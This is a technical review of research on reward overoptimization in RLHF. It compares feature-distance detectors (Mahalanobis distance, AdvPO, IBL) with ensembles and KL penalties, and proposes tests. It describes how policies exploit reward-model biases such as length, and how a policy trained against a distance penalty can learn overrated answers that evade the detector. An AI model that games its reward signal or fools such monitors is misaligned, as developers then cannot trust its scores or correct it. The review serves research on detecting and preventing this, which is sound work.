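In two dimensions, the shift adds 25 to a squared distance that averages 2, so the detector catches almost every shifted answer. In 100 dimensions, the shift raises the average from 100 to 125, which is still below the threshold, and the detector misses about three shifted answers in four. In 4,096 dimensions, the detector is only about twice as likely to flag a shifted answer as an ordinary one. The shift would have to be about 6 standard deviations in 100 dimensions, and nearly 15 in 4,096, for the detector to have an even chance of catching it.

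Dilution is much less of a problem for averages. If a policy writes 1,000 such answers, the standard error of their average squared distance in 4,096 dimensions is about 2.9. An increase of 25 in that average is unmistakable, even though the detector would miss almost every answer individually. This may partly explain why AdvPO's uncertainty followed the reward gap so closely over a training run.

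Testing fewer directions would help if developers knew which ones to keep. Only movement along the direction of the head's weights changes the score, but testing that direction alone would flag high-scoring answers whether or not they deserved their scores, because an answer's position along it is its score. Exploits are easier to detect when they change many features at once or change one by a large amount, and the rambling answers that GPT-4 labeled as hacked may well be exploits of this kind.

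### Errors in familiar territory

A better feature space or distance might help with all of these failures, but neither can help when the reward model is wrong about answers that are common in the reference data.

Balachandran found a clear demonstration by accident in a test on scanned documents. The detector was supposed to flag memos as foreign, but the reference data included memos. Its AUROC was 0.326, far below chance, even though a linear classifier trained with labels could separate the memos perfectly. After he removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. He then ran 20 controlled comparisons with image classifiers, keeping the network fixed and changing only the reference set. The better of two distance measures had AUROCs between 0.25 and 0.78 when the reference set included the supposedly foreign class, and between 0.81 and 1.00 when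 it did not. Balachandran treats this overlap as a mistake in building benchmarks, but it is normal for a reward model with a learned bias, because the reference data includes answers that the model overrates.

Neither the Mahalanobis distance nor AdvPO's matrix M uses the annotators' choices. Suppose a developer freezes the features, swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in every preference pair and retrains the head. The new head reverses every ranking, including those the old head got right, but every distance and every value of AdvPO's root stays the same. The Bayesian head's uncertainty doesn't change either, because swapping the answers in a pair only reverses the sign of their feature difference, and the sign cancels when the formula multiplies that difference by itself.

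Annotators' preference for length works like a milder version of this swap. Suppose pairs of equally good answers differ by one unit of length, and annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then learns a weight of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points per unit, when the correct weight is zero. The standard error of the weight is about 0.065 with 1,000 such pairs and about 0.0065 with 100,000. Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators therefore reduces the estimated uncertainty but not the error in the weight.

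A policy can exploit this bias without leaving the familiar region. If one unit is a standard deviation of length in the reference data, an answer two units longer than average gains 0.8 points from its length alone. If length is independent of the other features, this adds only 4 to the squared distance. With 4,096 features, the squared distance varies far more than that among ordinary answers.

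Distance can still limit the damage. An answer 20 units longer than average would gain 8 undeserved points but add 400 to its squared distance, which is well outside the ordinary range. A penalty might therefore stop the policy from extending the bias indefinitely, as it did in the experiments where summaries kept getting longer. The choice of reference answers also matters. If the SFT model writes short answers and the preference data contain many long ones, a policy that starts writing at length will look unfamiliar compared with the SFT answers but familiar compared with the preference data. Neither distance indicates whether people would prefer the longer answer.

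## Whether feature distance tracks reward error in practice

Zhang and colleagues found that the last-layer features of ordinary reward models signal overoptimization, but Miao and colleagues found that they don't do so reliably.

Both groups fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on ShareGPT and used dialogues from Anthropic HH, so the data probably don't explain the conflict. The measurements differ much more:

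| | Zhang and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure in ordinary features | U, computed from all the features | Outliers in a two-dimensional plot |
| Reference answers | Preference data | Answers from the SFT model |
| Unit of comparison | Averages during a training run | Single answers |
| Evidence of failure | Gap between proxy and gold reward | Faults that GPT-4 identified |

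### How both findings could be true

The unit of comparison probably matters most. Zhang and colleagues trained with batches of 64 answers and logged the results every ten steps. Suppose each logged point averages one batch, and average U rises in a straight line over the run. Chance variation in each point then has a standard deviation one eighth that of single answers. For U to reach its correlation of 0.984 with the reward gap, its average has to rise over the run by about 2.4 times the standard deviation of single answers. A random answer from the end would then have a higher U than a random answer from the start about 95% of the time.

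So the change in the policy is probably detectable from ordinary features, even in single answers. But this calculation compares early answers with late ones, so it doesn't show whether distance separates good answers from bad ones at the same stage. If training moves nearly everything the policy writes away from the familiar region, late answers that are still good will be far from it too. Miao and colleagues saw this pattern in the ordinary feature space, where the outliers included both normal and hacked answers.

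The labels may also have made the ordinary features look worse than they are. Because GPT-4 labeled only conspicuous faults as hacking, some of the "normal" outliers could be answers that the reward model overrated, in which case flagging them was correct. A gold model might have identified these answers, although it also misses some errors.

The choice of reference answers could also have made more normal answers look like outliers. The preference data came from a different assistant, so a policy that learned to write more like the preferred answers would move away from the SFT model's answers. Miao and colleagues would count this as leaving the reference distribution, while U might hardly change. This can't be the whole explanation, because they used the same SFT answers as the reference in InfoRM's space, and the normal answers stayed close to them there.

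The remaining difference is the formula. Without a Mahalanobis histogram for the ordinary space, it isn't clear whether the features or the plot failed.

### An energy score that trusts high rewards

In an early translation experiment, LeVine and colleagues tested whether a detector can identify answers that a reward model is likely to misjudge. The small OpenAssistant reward model they used, built on the language model DeBERTa, lost 6.6 percentage points of accuracy when only the summaries were in a foreign language and 2.0 points when only the posts were.

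The reward model also became more overconfident on translated summaries, where the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points. Confidence here is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the answer the model prefers. The team also tested summaries with words inserted, deleted or replaced at random. Light damage lowered accuracy faster than confidence, but heavy damage lowered confidence as well, and the gap became smaller than on undamaged text. The original labels may no longer be correct for heavily damaged summaries, as the team acknowledges, but the pattern suggests that confidence is most misleading on moderately unfamiliar answers. The translations behaved like summaries with about 15% of their words altered. A detector would be most useful in this range, but unfamiliar answers are also harder to detect there.

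As its detector, the team adapted the energy score from image classification. For two answers a and b to one prompt, it is

E = −log(exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b)))

and a higher value means a less familiar pair. Its AUROC of 73% and false-positive rate of 71% on translated summaries improved to 77% and 60% when the posts were translated too.

The energy score, E, is unsuitable for catching overoptimization because it treats high outputs as a sign of familiarity. This works for a classifier, whose output for a class rises when an image resembles the training images of that class, but a reward model's output rises when an answer seems good. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, E is −1.31. If the rewards are 6 and 5, E is −6.31, so the pair looks more familiar only because both rewards are higher. For a single answer with reward r, E is −r. Using this as the uncertainty in the pessimistic score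 gives r + λr, which ranks answers exactly as the reward alone does.

The energy score could detect the translations only because they tended to receive lower rewards. An optimizer searches for answers with high rewards, and the more the reward model overrates an answer, the safer that answer looks by the energy score. LeVine and colleagues chose a score that needs only the model's outputs because developers may not have access to its hidden states or training data. They did not test feature distance, so their weak results are not evidence against it.

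### Uncertainty on ordinary comparisons

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, included a feature distance, the Bayesian linear head. The other three methods were an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's final features and measures how much the reward changes.

The team trained each method on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They tested them on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Each method gave every answer an interval of r ± βu, where u is its uncertainty and β a fixed multiplier. If the intervals of two answers did not overlap, the team counted the comparison as confident. With W for the share of all pairs ranked correctly, C for the share that were confident and correct, and F for the share that were confident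 and wrong, the score was

C / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − F / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

Suppose a method ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 50 of them confidently, and ranks 20 wrongly, five of them confidently. It scores 0.50/0.84 − 0.05/0.36, or about 0.46. The Bayesian head leads in most settings, which is the most favorable evidence that a feature distance can help judge single comparisons.

However, the score doesn't isolate what the distance contributes. If every answer had the same uncertainty, two intervals would fail to overlap whenever the rewards differed by more than a fixed amount. Reward models tend to be right more often when the difference is large, so a method with no information about the uncertainty of individual answers could still score well. None of the four methods had a constant uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Bayesian head gained from its distance and how much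 from its rewards.

The calibration results have a similar limit. For the two Qwen models the team examined most closely, every method had an average gap below 0.1 between predicted and actual preference probabilities. A method can achieve that average without identifying which of its errors are large. The team also attributes the diminishing gains from larger models to overconfidence.

### Uncertainty on direct ratings

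Direct ratings, unlike comparisons, show the error on a single answer. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 13 uncertainty methods on three datasets with such ratings: HelpSteer for helpfulness, UltraFeedback for overall quality and PKU-SafeRLHF for severity of harm. Each method predicted the ratings of held-out answers and ranked the answers by uncertainty. The team then measured each method's prediction error on the half of the answers it was most certain about. Their own method predicts several quantiles of an answer's rating and uses the width of the resulting interval, adjusted on held-out data, as its uncertainty.

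The table gives the mean squared error for four of the rows:

| Answers included | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Most certain half, dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Most certain half, deep ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Most certain half, Pan and colleagues | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Part of these large reductions comes from selecting answers whose ratings are easy to predict. On UltraFeedback, the ensemble cut the squared error by 68%, but R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, rose only from 0.563 to 0.632. Those figures imply that the ratings had a variance of about 3.4 in a random half but only 1.3 in the ensemble's most certain half, so the ensemble had mostly selected answers with similar ratings.

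If the similar ratings were mostly high, this could be a problem during optimization. The method would have learned to treat answers that look good as safe, and a policy optimizing the reward produces answers that all look good. The published figures don't show whether the ratings were high, so a better test would compare answers with the same predicted reward.

None of the 13 methods measures feature distance. One listed baseline, a variational Bayesian last layer, has uncertainty that depends on the features much as the Bayesian head's does, but it is missing from the results table. Pan and colleagues also tested only existing answers, and caution that their method may become less reliable if the policy's answers shift far from the data used to adjust the intervals. An interval can be wide where annotators' ratings varied and still not widen on answers unlike any they rated.

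### Other tests on hidden states

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that distance in reward model features fell as reward uncertainty rose, the opposite of what a distance-based flag would need. The study compared policies trained with direct preference optimization at several values of β, which sets how strongly training holds a policy to its starting point. For each answer, it averaged the hidden states in the reward model's second-to-last layer over all tokens, then computed the cosine distance to the average for a sample of UltraFeedback answers. As β increased, this distance fell (rank correlation −1.00), while the uncertainty of a reward model ensemble rose (+1.00).

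The paper attributes this to the policies writing less varied answers, which crowded into a small region where the reward models disagreed. This resembles the theoretical case in which unfamiliar answers cluster near the center of the reference data and look safer than ordinary ones. A detector that flags only large distances would have ranked the policies in the opposite order from the ensemble.

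This result is still weak evidence against feature distance in general. Cosine distance ignores how much the reference data vary in each direction, and it also failed in InfoRM's space, where Mahalanobis distance worked. A rank correlation uses only the order of the settings. With three values of β, a perfect ordering in a given direction would occur by chance one time in six, and with five values one time in 120. Disagreement within an ensemble is also not the same as reward error, so the distance could have matched the error on some answers where it did not match the disagreement.

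A trained classifier can use a reward model's features to detect unfamiliar text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) froze Starling-RM-7B, an open reward model, and trained a single linear layer on its last hidden state to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. The unfamiliar training examples were synthetic, but the classifier also recognized real unfamiliar text accurately. It was meant to warn developers when a reward model that is good at one kind of task, such as chat, is scoring another, such as reasoning. The classifier identifies the type of text but does not detect whether the score is wrong.

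The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a broader move from checking for known symptoms, such as length, to using detectors based on hidden states. One of its examples, Adversarial Reward Auditing, trains a separate network on features from the reward model's second-to-last layer instead of fitting a density to them.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared the policy's hidden states for groups of eight overoptimized and eight normal answers and found clear differences in the similarity of those states. But the hidden states for the same answer also changed substantially as the policy trained, so a reference distribution from the start of training would soon be out of date. A frozen reward model doesn't have this problem, because its features for a given answer stay the same.

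The closest thing to a test of individual answers uses text instead of features. Dai and colleagues found that their proxy agreed less often with the gold model on answers that contained unsupported tokens. They had dismissed existing out-of-distribution detectors for this purpose because these need information about the unfamiliar data. That objection doesn't apply to Mahalanobis distance, which needs only familiar answers.

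No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the reward errors of individual answers with those answers' Mahalanobis distances in an ordinary reward model's features. The same appears true of nearest-neighbor distance, which is the distance from an answer to the most similar reference answers, and of density estimates from normalizing flows, which are networks that learn a more flexible density than a Gaussian.

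### A test that could settle the question

For a decisive test, researchers would start with the usual gold-model design and optimize a policy against the proxy alone until gold reward had clearly fallen. They would then sample many answers per prompt from that policy and pair answers to the same prompt that have nearly equal proxy rewards and lengths. For each pair, they would check whether the answer with the larger feature distance had the lower gold reward. If distance contained no information about reward error, this would happen half the time.

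Comparing answers with the same proxy reward keeps distance from looking useful just because it tracks the proxy reward. Suppose gold reward and reward error are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the proxy reward is their sum. Let distance equal the proxy reward plus unrelated noise, also with a variance of 1. Distance then has a correlation of 0.58 with reward error, which looks useful. But among answers with the same proxy reward, the correlation is zero, because only the noise makes their distances differ. Matching also removes the need to put the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale, because if two answers have the same proxy reward, the one with the lower gold reward is more overrated.

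Although U bounds errors in both directions, AdvPO's theory predicts that when the answers in these pairs have the same high proxy reward, the one with the larger uncertainty should be worse on average. Suppose the gold rewards of answers to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an answer's proxy reward is 3 points above their average. If the proxy's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the answer's expected gold reward is 2.4 points above average. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the expected gold reward is only 1.5 points above average.

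The answers need to be matched for length because policies often learn to write longer ones, which changes the features and can also earn undeserved reward. A distance that only detected length would be no better than counting tokens. Taking all the answers from one late stage of optimization removes the drift that may explain the high correlations in the AdvPO experiment.

The test should compare U, Mahalanobis distance with each set of reference answers, and ensemble disagreement on the same pairs. It should also compute Mahalanobis distance in the ordinary features, in those features reduced to 128 dimensions, and in InfoRM's compressed features, to separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of having fewer dimensions. InfoRM would have to score the same answers as the other models without serving as the proxy, since changing the proxy would also change which answers the policy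 produced. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a success rate of 55% would be distinguishable from chance.

A gold model can share the proxy's biases, so the researchers should repeat the test with another standard of quality. Math problems are suitable because each answer is right or wrong. The researchers could discard badly formatted answers, pair a right answer with a wrong one that has the same proxy reward and a similar length, and check which is farther from the reference data. For open-ended questions, people could judge a few hundred matched pairs without seeing the distances.

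## Whether feature-distance penalties beat ensembles and KL penalties

Developers can judge a penalty by training policies with and without it and comparing the policies' answers, even if they don't know exactly what the penalty measures. Zhang and colleagues did this for AdvPO and Miao and colleagues for IBL, and both teams report wins over ensembles and over policies trained without feature distance. Most comparisons favor feature distance, but the largest margins are due more to other differences between the runs.

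### AdvPO against PPO and small ensembles

For these tests, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences. They compared policies in pairs on 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. If its verdicts conflicted or it chose a tie, three people voted.

The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the method named first. The per-answer penalty subtracts U from each answer's score, while full AdvPO penalizes the average feature difference from the reference answers.

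| Contest | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Per-answer penalty vs. PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Per-answer penalty vs. three 3B reward models | 39.5 / 29.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 8 / 26 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with reference answers | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO vs. AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
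| AdvPO vs. three 3B reward models | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |

The per-answer penalty is the simplest test of feature distance because it changes only the score that PPO maximizes. It leads plain PPO by 6.5 points on Anthropic HH and by 20 on TL;DR. With so few prompts, the 95% margins of error are about 11 and 17 points, so only the TL;DR lead is clearly more than chance.

Full AdvPO led PPO by 57 points on TL;DR, but it used reference answers that PPO didn't have. When PPO also used them, the lead fell to 16 points on TL;DR, but only from 11 to 10.5 on Anthropic HH. Without reference answers, AdvPO lost to the full method by 57 points on TL;DR, the same margin as plain PPO. Leads over different opponents can't simply be added or subtracted, but the reference answers seem to explain most of the TL;DR gain.

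It is surprising that subtracting the reference answer's reward helped PPO so much, because it lowers the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount and so in theory doesn't change which policy is best. The improvement probably comes from steadier training.

The leads of 16 and 10.5 points over PPO with reference answers have margins of error of about 19 and 11 points. Neither lead is conclusive alone, although chance is less likely to explain both.

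These results also complicate the theoretical argument that AdvPO works better because it is less pessimistic than a per-answer penalty. On TL;DR, the per-answer penalty lost to full AdvPO by 37 points, while AdvPO without reference answers lost by 57. On Anthropic HH, the per-answer penalty lost by 11.5 points and AdvPO without reference answers lost by only 6. Without reference answers, the less pessimistic method was therefore not consistently better.

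All these runs included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, so they test whether adding a feature-distance penalty to a KL penalty helps. In the team's gold-model experiment, which had no KL penalty, plain PPO's gold reward declined, while AdvPO's stayed high and its policy remained close to the SFT model. Neither experiment compares AdvPO alone with a KL penalty alone.

The team also used different rules to choose the final policies. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, while for AdvPO they looked for a high reward without a continuous rise in uncertainty. The validation reward came from the proxy, so the PPO rule could select a policy that had already overoptimized, whereas the AdvPO rule included a form of early stopping. Applying the AdvPO rule to the PPO runs would show how much of the lead comes from the penalty.

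The ensemble was a weak baseline. Its three small reward models started from OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA, and matched AdvPO's single reward model only in total size. Matching total size is a reasonable way to equalize memory, but it means the two methods differ in their rewards as well as their uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* found that model size and initialization affected the quality of uncertainty-aware reward models more than other design choices did, and the ensemble differed from AdvPO's reward model in both.

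This ensemble's disagreement had also fallen on TL;DR as the reward gap widened, so penalizing disagreement could push a policy toward overrated answers. The team did not train a policy with the more reliable ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models. AdvPO also beat an ensemble of five LoRA adapters, by 65.5% to 19% on Anthropic HH and 84% to 16% on TL;DR. The team built two versions of the LoRA ensemble and reported whichever version did better on each dataset.

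### IBL with the same reward model

Miao and colleagues compared IBL with all three ways of combining an ensemble's scores. On Llama2-7B, the strongest of these was worst-case optimization, which uses the ensemble's lowest score. GPT-4 rated IBL's answers better on 45.5% of helpfulness prompts and the ensemble's better on 16.7%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 51.3% and 14.9%.

Most of this advantage comes from InfoRM, the compressed reward model, rather than from IBL, the distance penalty. Without the penalty, InfoRM already led the same ensemble by 26.3 points on helpfulness and 32.8 on harmlessness. Adding IBL raised these leads to 28.8 and 36.4. Across all four base models, InfoRM's leads without the penalty ranged from 14.5 to 39.5 points, and IBL added between 2 and 12.

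The ensembles also appear to have run without a KL penalty, although Coste and colleagues found that ensembles needed one to eliminate overoptimization under PPO. A fairer comparison would use an ensemble of InfoRM models with a small KL penalty.

Comparing only runs that use InfoRM isolates the effect of the penalty. The table gives IBL's wins, ties and losses against InfoRM with no penalty and InfoRM with a KL penalty, in percent:

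| Base model | No penalty, helpfulness | No penalty, harmlessness | KL, helpfulness | KL, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 53.4 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 38.5 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 20.8 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 49.1 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 37.7 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 33.4 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 39.5 / 27.2 |
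| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 40.4 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 45.6 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 31.8 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 40.9 / 27.5 |

Across all four models, IBL leads the unpenalized policy by 15 to 26 points on harmlessness prompts but the KL-penalized policy by only 4 to 6, so a KL penalty does nearly as well on these prompts. On helpfulness prompts, IBL leads the unpenalized policy by just 3 to 12 points and the KL-penalized policy by 34 to 46. The KL penalty evidently made answers to helpfulness prompts worse, even though InfoRM alone had already removed the visible hacking on them. The same pattern holds on two sets of prompts from outside the training data, one of general instructions and one about safety.

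This is the best evidence for penalizing feature distance instead of KL divergence. IBL prevented about as much damage on harmlessness prompts as the KL penalty did, without hurting results on helpfulness prompts the way the KL penalty did. One would expect this if KL penalties suppress harmless rewording.

The size of the advantage depends on the KL weight. The team chose it from eight values between 0.0001 and 1, and chose IBL's weight from three values between 0.001 and 0.1, so the KL penalty had more chances to do well. Yet averaged over the two prompt types, the KL-penalized Llama2-7B policy lost to IBL by about 25 points, while the unpenalized policy lost by only 13. The other three models also did worse on this average with the KL penalty than without it. This is puzzling because a weight of 0.0001 is almost no penalty, so it would probably have beaten the weight the team used. They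 must have been tuning for something other than this average. An intermediate weight might have kept most of the benefit on harmlessness prompts while losing less on helpfulness prompts.

Other penalties are also sensitive to their weights. When Sun and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty on their own reward model's uncertainty, a weight of 10 worked best, a weight of zero performed about the same as an ordinary reward model, and a weight of 50 kept the policy from learning a stable strategy. A comparison that tests each method at only one weight can therefore reflect the tuning as much as the methods.

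IBL also helps less when there is less hacking to prevent. In another Llama2-7B experiment, Miao and colleagues used two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt instead of equal numbers. IBL's lead over no penalty fell from 4 to 2.3 points on helpfulness and from 22.9 to 8.7 on harmlessness. Even with 1,000 test prompts, a lead of 2.3 points would be within the margin of error.

GPT-4 judged every pair of answers in both orders, which reduces its bias toward whichever answer comes first. A general preference for long answers is unlikely to explain IBL's wins, because IBL made answers shorter. But GPT-4 can miss errors that are stated confidently, and the experiments had no human judges to catch them.

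A developer can also use the distance to decide when to stop training, without adding a penalty. In a Llama2-7B run against a standard reward model, stopping as MOP began to rise produced a better policy than training against the same reward model with a KL penalty. Comparisons of penalties should therefore include early stopping as a baseline.

### An outside test of AdvPO

Ono and colleagues, who did not help develop AdvPO, included it in their 2026 experiments. Their policies had between 1 and 3 billion parameters and wrote either TL;DR summaries or answers to AlpacaFarm instructions. The gold model that compared these outputs with human-written ones was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the two smaller policy sizes and GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger ones.

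For the KL baseline, the team used Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The ensemble baseline used three reward models and penalized the variance of their scores. The table gives win rates against the human-written answers. Figures with ± are means and standard deviations over three training runs, and the other results for trained policies come from one run each.

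| Task and policy | SFT model | KL penalty | Ensemble | AdvPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 6.1 ± 3.6 | 47.0 ± 2.6 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 59.6 ± 5.3 | 58.1 ± 1.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 ± 6.5 | 38.1 | 69.1 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 ± 2.3 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 38.3 | 36.0 ± 7.0 |
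| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 ± 4.0 | 46.9 | 48.6 ± 0.9 |

AdvPO's results are mixed. On TL;DR, it did much better than the KL penalty with the smallest Pythia model and clearly worse with the smaller Qwen model. With the two larger models, the differences were within the variation between runs. On AlpacaFarm, AdvPO did better than the KL penalty but hardly differed from the SFT model, so it prevented damage without producing a noticeably better policy.

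AdvPO beat the ensemble in four of the six settings, but by wide margins only with the Pythia models. The ensemble again used smaller reward models, so that their total size matched that of AdvPO's single one. With Pythia 1B, the ensemble did worse than the SFT model, and Ono and colleagues found that using larger reward models did not help. The ensemble's smaller models therefore don't fully explain AdvPO's success, at least in that setting.

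The team chose every method's settings by its win rate under the gold model. This treats the methods alike, but developers have no gold model in practice, so their win rates would probably be lower. The team's own method, which measures each answer's feature distance from the others for the same prompt, had the highest win rate in five of the six comparisons, and BSPO had the highest in the other. With Pythia 1B, the team's method reached a win rate of 60.0%. Its final gold reward was also higher than the KL-penalized run's peak, so stopping that run at its best point would not have matched it.

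The feature-distance penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was largest when the reward model was trained on only 116,000 pairs, and it shrank with more data and larger models. Feature distance may therefore matter less for developers with a large, well-trained reward model.

No independent team appears to have published a comparison of IBL with competing methods in 2025 or 2026. Dai and colleagues tested KL penalties and ensembles against the same gold model but did not include a feature-distance penalty.

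### Memory, compute and access

Feature-distance penalties add very little memory. At four bytes per entry, AdvPO's matrix for 4,096 features takes about 67 megabytes, and IBL's covariance matrix for 128 features takes about 66 kilobytes. An ensemble needs about 14 gigabytes for each extra 7-billion-parameter reward model, and a KL penalty needs the same amount for a copy of an SFT model of that size. AdvPO as tested also needs this copy because it keeps the KL penalty, but IBL can run without it.

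Miao and colleagues count a few thousand to 65,000 operations for IBL and 30,000 to 150,000 for a KL penalty, which needs one for each token in the vocabulary. Both are tiny compared with running a language model, so it matters more that IBL doesn't need the SFT model to process every answer.

AdvPO's formula is simple, but it trains more slowly than the KL baseline. Using eight GPUs, Ono and colleagues measured 10.9 seconds per training step for AdvPO with Pythia 1B, compared with 7.5 for the KL baseline. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the times were 16.3 and 10.7 seconds. They attribute the difference to AdvPO's modified optimization procedure. Their ensemble of small models was as fast as the KL baseline, but an ensemble of full-size models would need more memory.

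Access to the reward model and its data may matter more than speed. Unlike a KL penalty, AdvPO needs the reward model's hidden states and preference data, and Ono and colleagues note that developers using another company's reward model often don't have those data. The company could solve this by publishing the matrix AdvPO computes from the data instead of the data themselves. IBL requires training an InfoRM model, so developers can't add it to an ordinary reward model they already have.

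### Combining the penalties

Feature distance and KL penalties can work together. Ono and colleagues tested Pythia 1B at several KL weights, with and without their distance-based correction. At a weight of 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without the correction. At 0.005 and 0.01, adding the correction gave better results than the KL penalty alone. The correction was therefore useful alongside a KL penalty but could not replace it. IBL could replace the KL penalty, perhaps because InfoRM was already harder to exploit.

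None of these contests combined feature distance with ensemble disagreement, although each can catch errors that the other misses.

### What a fair contest would hold fixed

A fair comparison would use the same reward in every run. Researchers could train several full-size reward models from one base model and have every policy maximize their average score. They could then compare no penalty, a KL penalty, a penalty on the models' disagreement, and a penalty on Mahalanobis distance averaged over the models' feature spaces. Because every run would benefit equally from averaging, any difference would come from the penalties. Repeating the comparison with InfoRM models would show whether distance works better in compressed features.

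Each penalty would need the same number of trial weights and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. Researchers should choose the weight and checkpoint using a small set of human judgments and keep the gold model for the final comparison, since developers wouldn't have one. They should also report results at every weight, separately for prompts where hacking is common and where it is rare, because a single average could hide the trade-off that appeared in the IBL experiments.

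Comparing these methods requires several training runs of each. In the outside test of AdvPO, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 7 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points and three runs per method, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a lead of less than 8 could easily be chance. Ten runs per method would reduce the standard error to about 2.2. More test prompts don't solve this, because they only make the comparison between two particular policies more precise.

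The comparison should also include larger models. The experiments with AdvPO and IBL used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues name models of around 70 billion as a next step.

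## Whether the detector keeps working once the policy is trained against it

Most of the evidence that feature distance tracks reward error comes from policies trained on the reward alone, where nothing pushed the distance up or down. With a distance penalty, training favors answers that combine a high score with a small distance, including overrated answers whose features look ordinary.

Suppose half of the high-scoring answers in an ordinary PPO run are overrated. A distance threshold passes 95% of the good answers and 5% of the overrated ones, so only 5% of the answers that pass are overrated. That figure applies to the answers this policy wrote. If a developer then trains a policy to score highly and stay under the threshold, the highest-scoring answers under the threshold become more common, however rare they were before. This training favors overrated answers because their scores are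 too high.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) likewise notes that a reward model's good predictions on the original data don't guarantee good behavior on answers from a policy optimized against it. The same is true of the distance once it is part of the objective. Correlations can change with the source of the answers. In Adv-RM, the gap between two models' scores had almost no correlation with gold reward on ordinary answers but a strong correlation on adversarial ones.

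### A linear reward with a distance penalty

A simple case shows what a distance penalty does to the best policy. Let z be an answer's features minus the reference mean, and let the reward be w · z. With IBL's form of penalty, the policy maximizes

w · z − γ√(zᵀΣ⁻¹z)

Let s = √(wᵀΣw), which is the standard deviation of the reward over the reference answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the highest reward available at distance k from the mean is ks, so the best penalized score at that distance is

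k(s − γ)

If γ exceeds s, moving away from the mean adds more penalty than reward, so the optimum is to stay at the mean. If γ is smaller than s, the penalized score keeps rising with distance, so the optimum is to move away without limit. With s = 2, a γ of 2.1 keeps the policy at the mean. With a γ of 1.9, the score rises by 0.1 for each unit of distance, so a distance of 1,000 scores higher than a distance of 10.

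Squaring the distance removes the sudden switch. The best penalized score at distance k is then ks − γk², which peaks at

k = s/(2γ)

With s = 2, the optimum is at distance 10 for γ = 0.1, 5 for γ = 0.2 and 1 for γ = 1. This penalty closely resembles the KL penalty. If the reference features are Gaussian and the KL divergence is computed on the features, a KL penalty of strength β moves the policy's mean to a distance of s/β. A squared distance penalty with γ = β/2 gives the same optimum.

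The effect of a given γ therefore depends on s. Developers should express γ as a multiple of s, which they can calculate before training by scoring the reference answers. A γ that worked with one reward model may have no effect with another whose scores are more spread out. If trial values of γ differ by factors of ten, one may barely affect training and the next may prevent learning.

Subtracting a penalty also shrinks the rewards, which Zhang and colleagues compare to lowering the learning rate. They multiply the penalized rewards to restore their original scale. In the linear case, this rescaling speeds up training without changing the final result.

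The published settings appear to be far below the linear threshold. IBL worked best at γ = 0.1. If s were as small as 0.1, two random SFT answers would typically differ in reward by about 0.14, which is a 53.5% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model with over 70% accuracy is unlikely to have such weak preferences, so s was probably larger, unless the team rescaled its rewards.

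AdvPO's penalty is also an unsquared distance, so by the same algebra its threshold for b is the square root of the sum of the squared scores of all the training answers. With 150,000 answers and typical scores of about 1, the threshold is near 390. The largest b Zhang and colleagues tried was 3.9. At that value, the penalty barely affects movement in directions the preference data cover well, though it can still be large in directions the data hardly cover.

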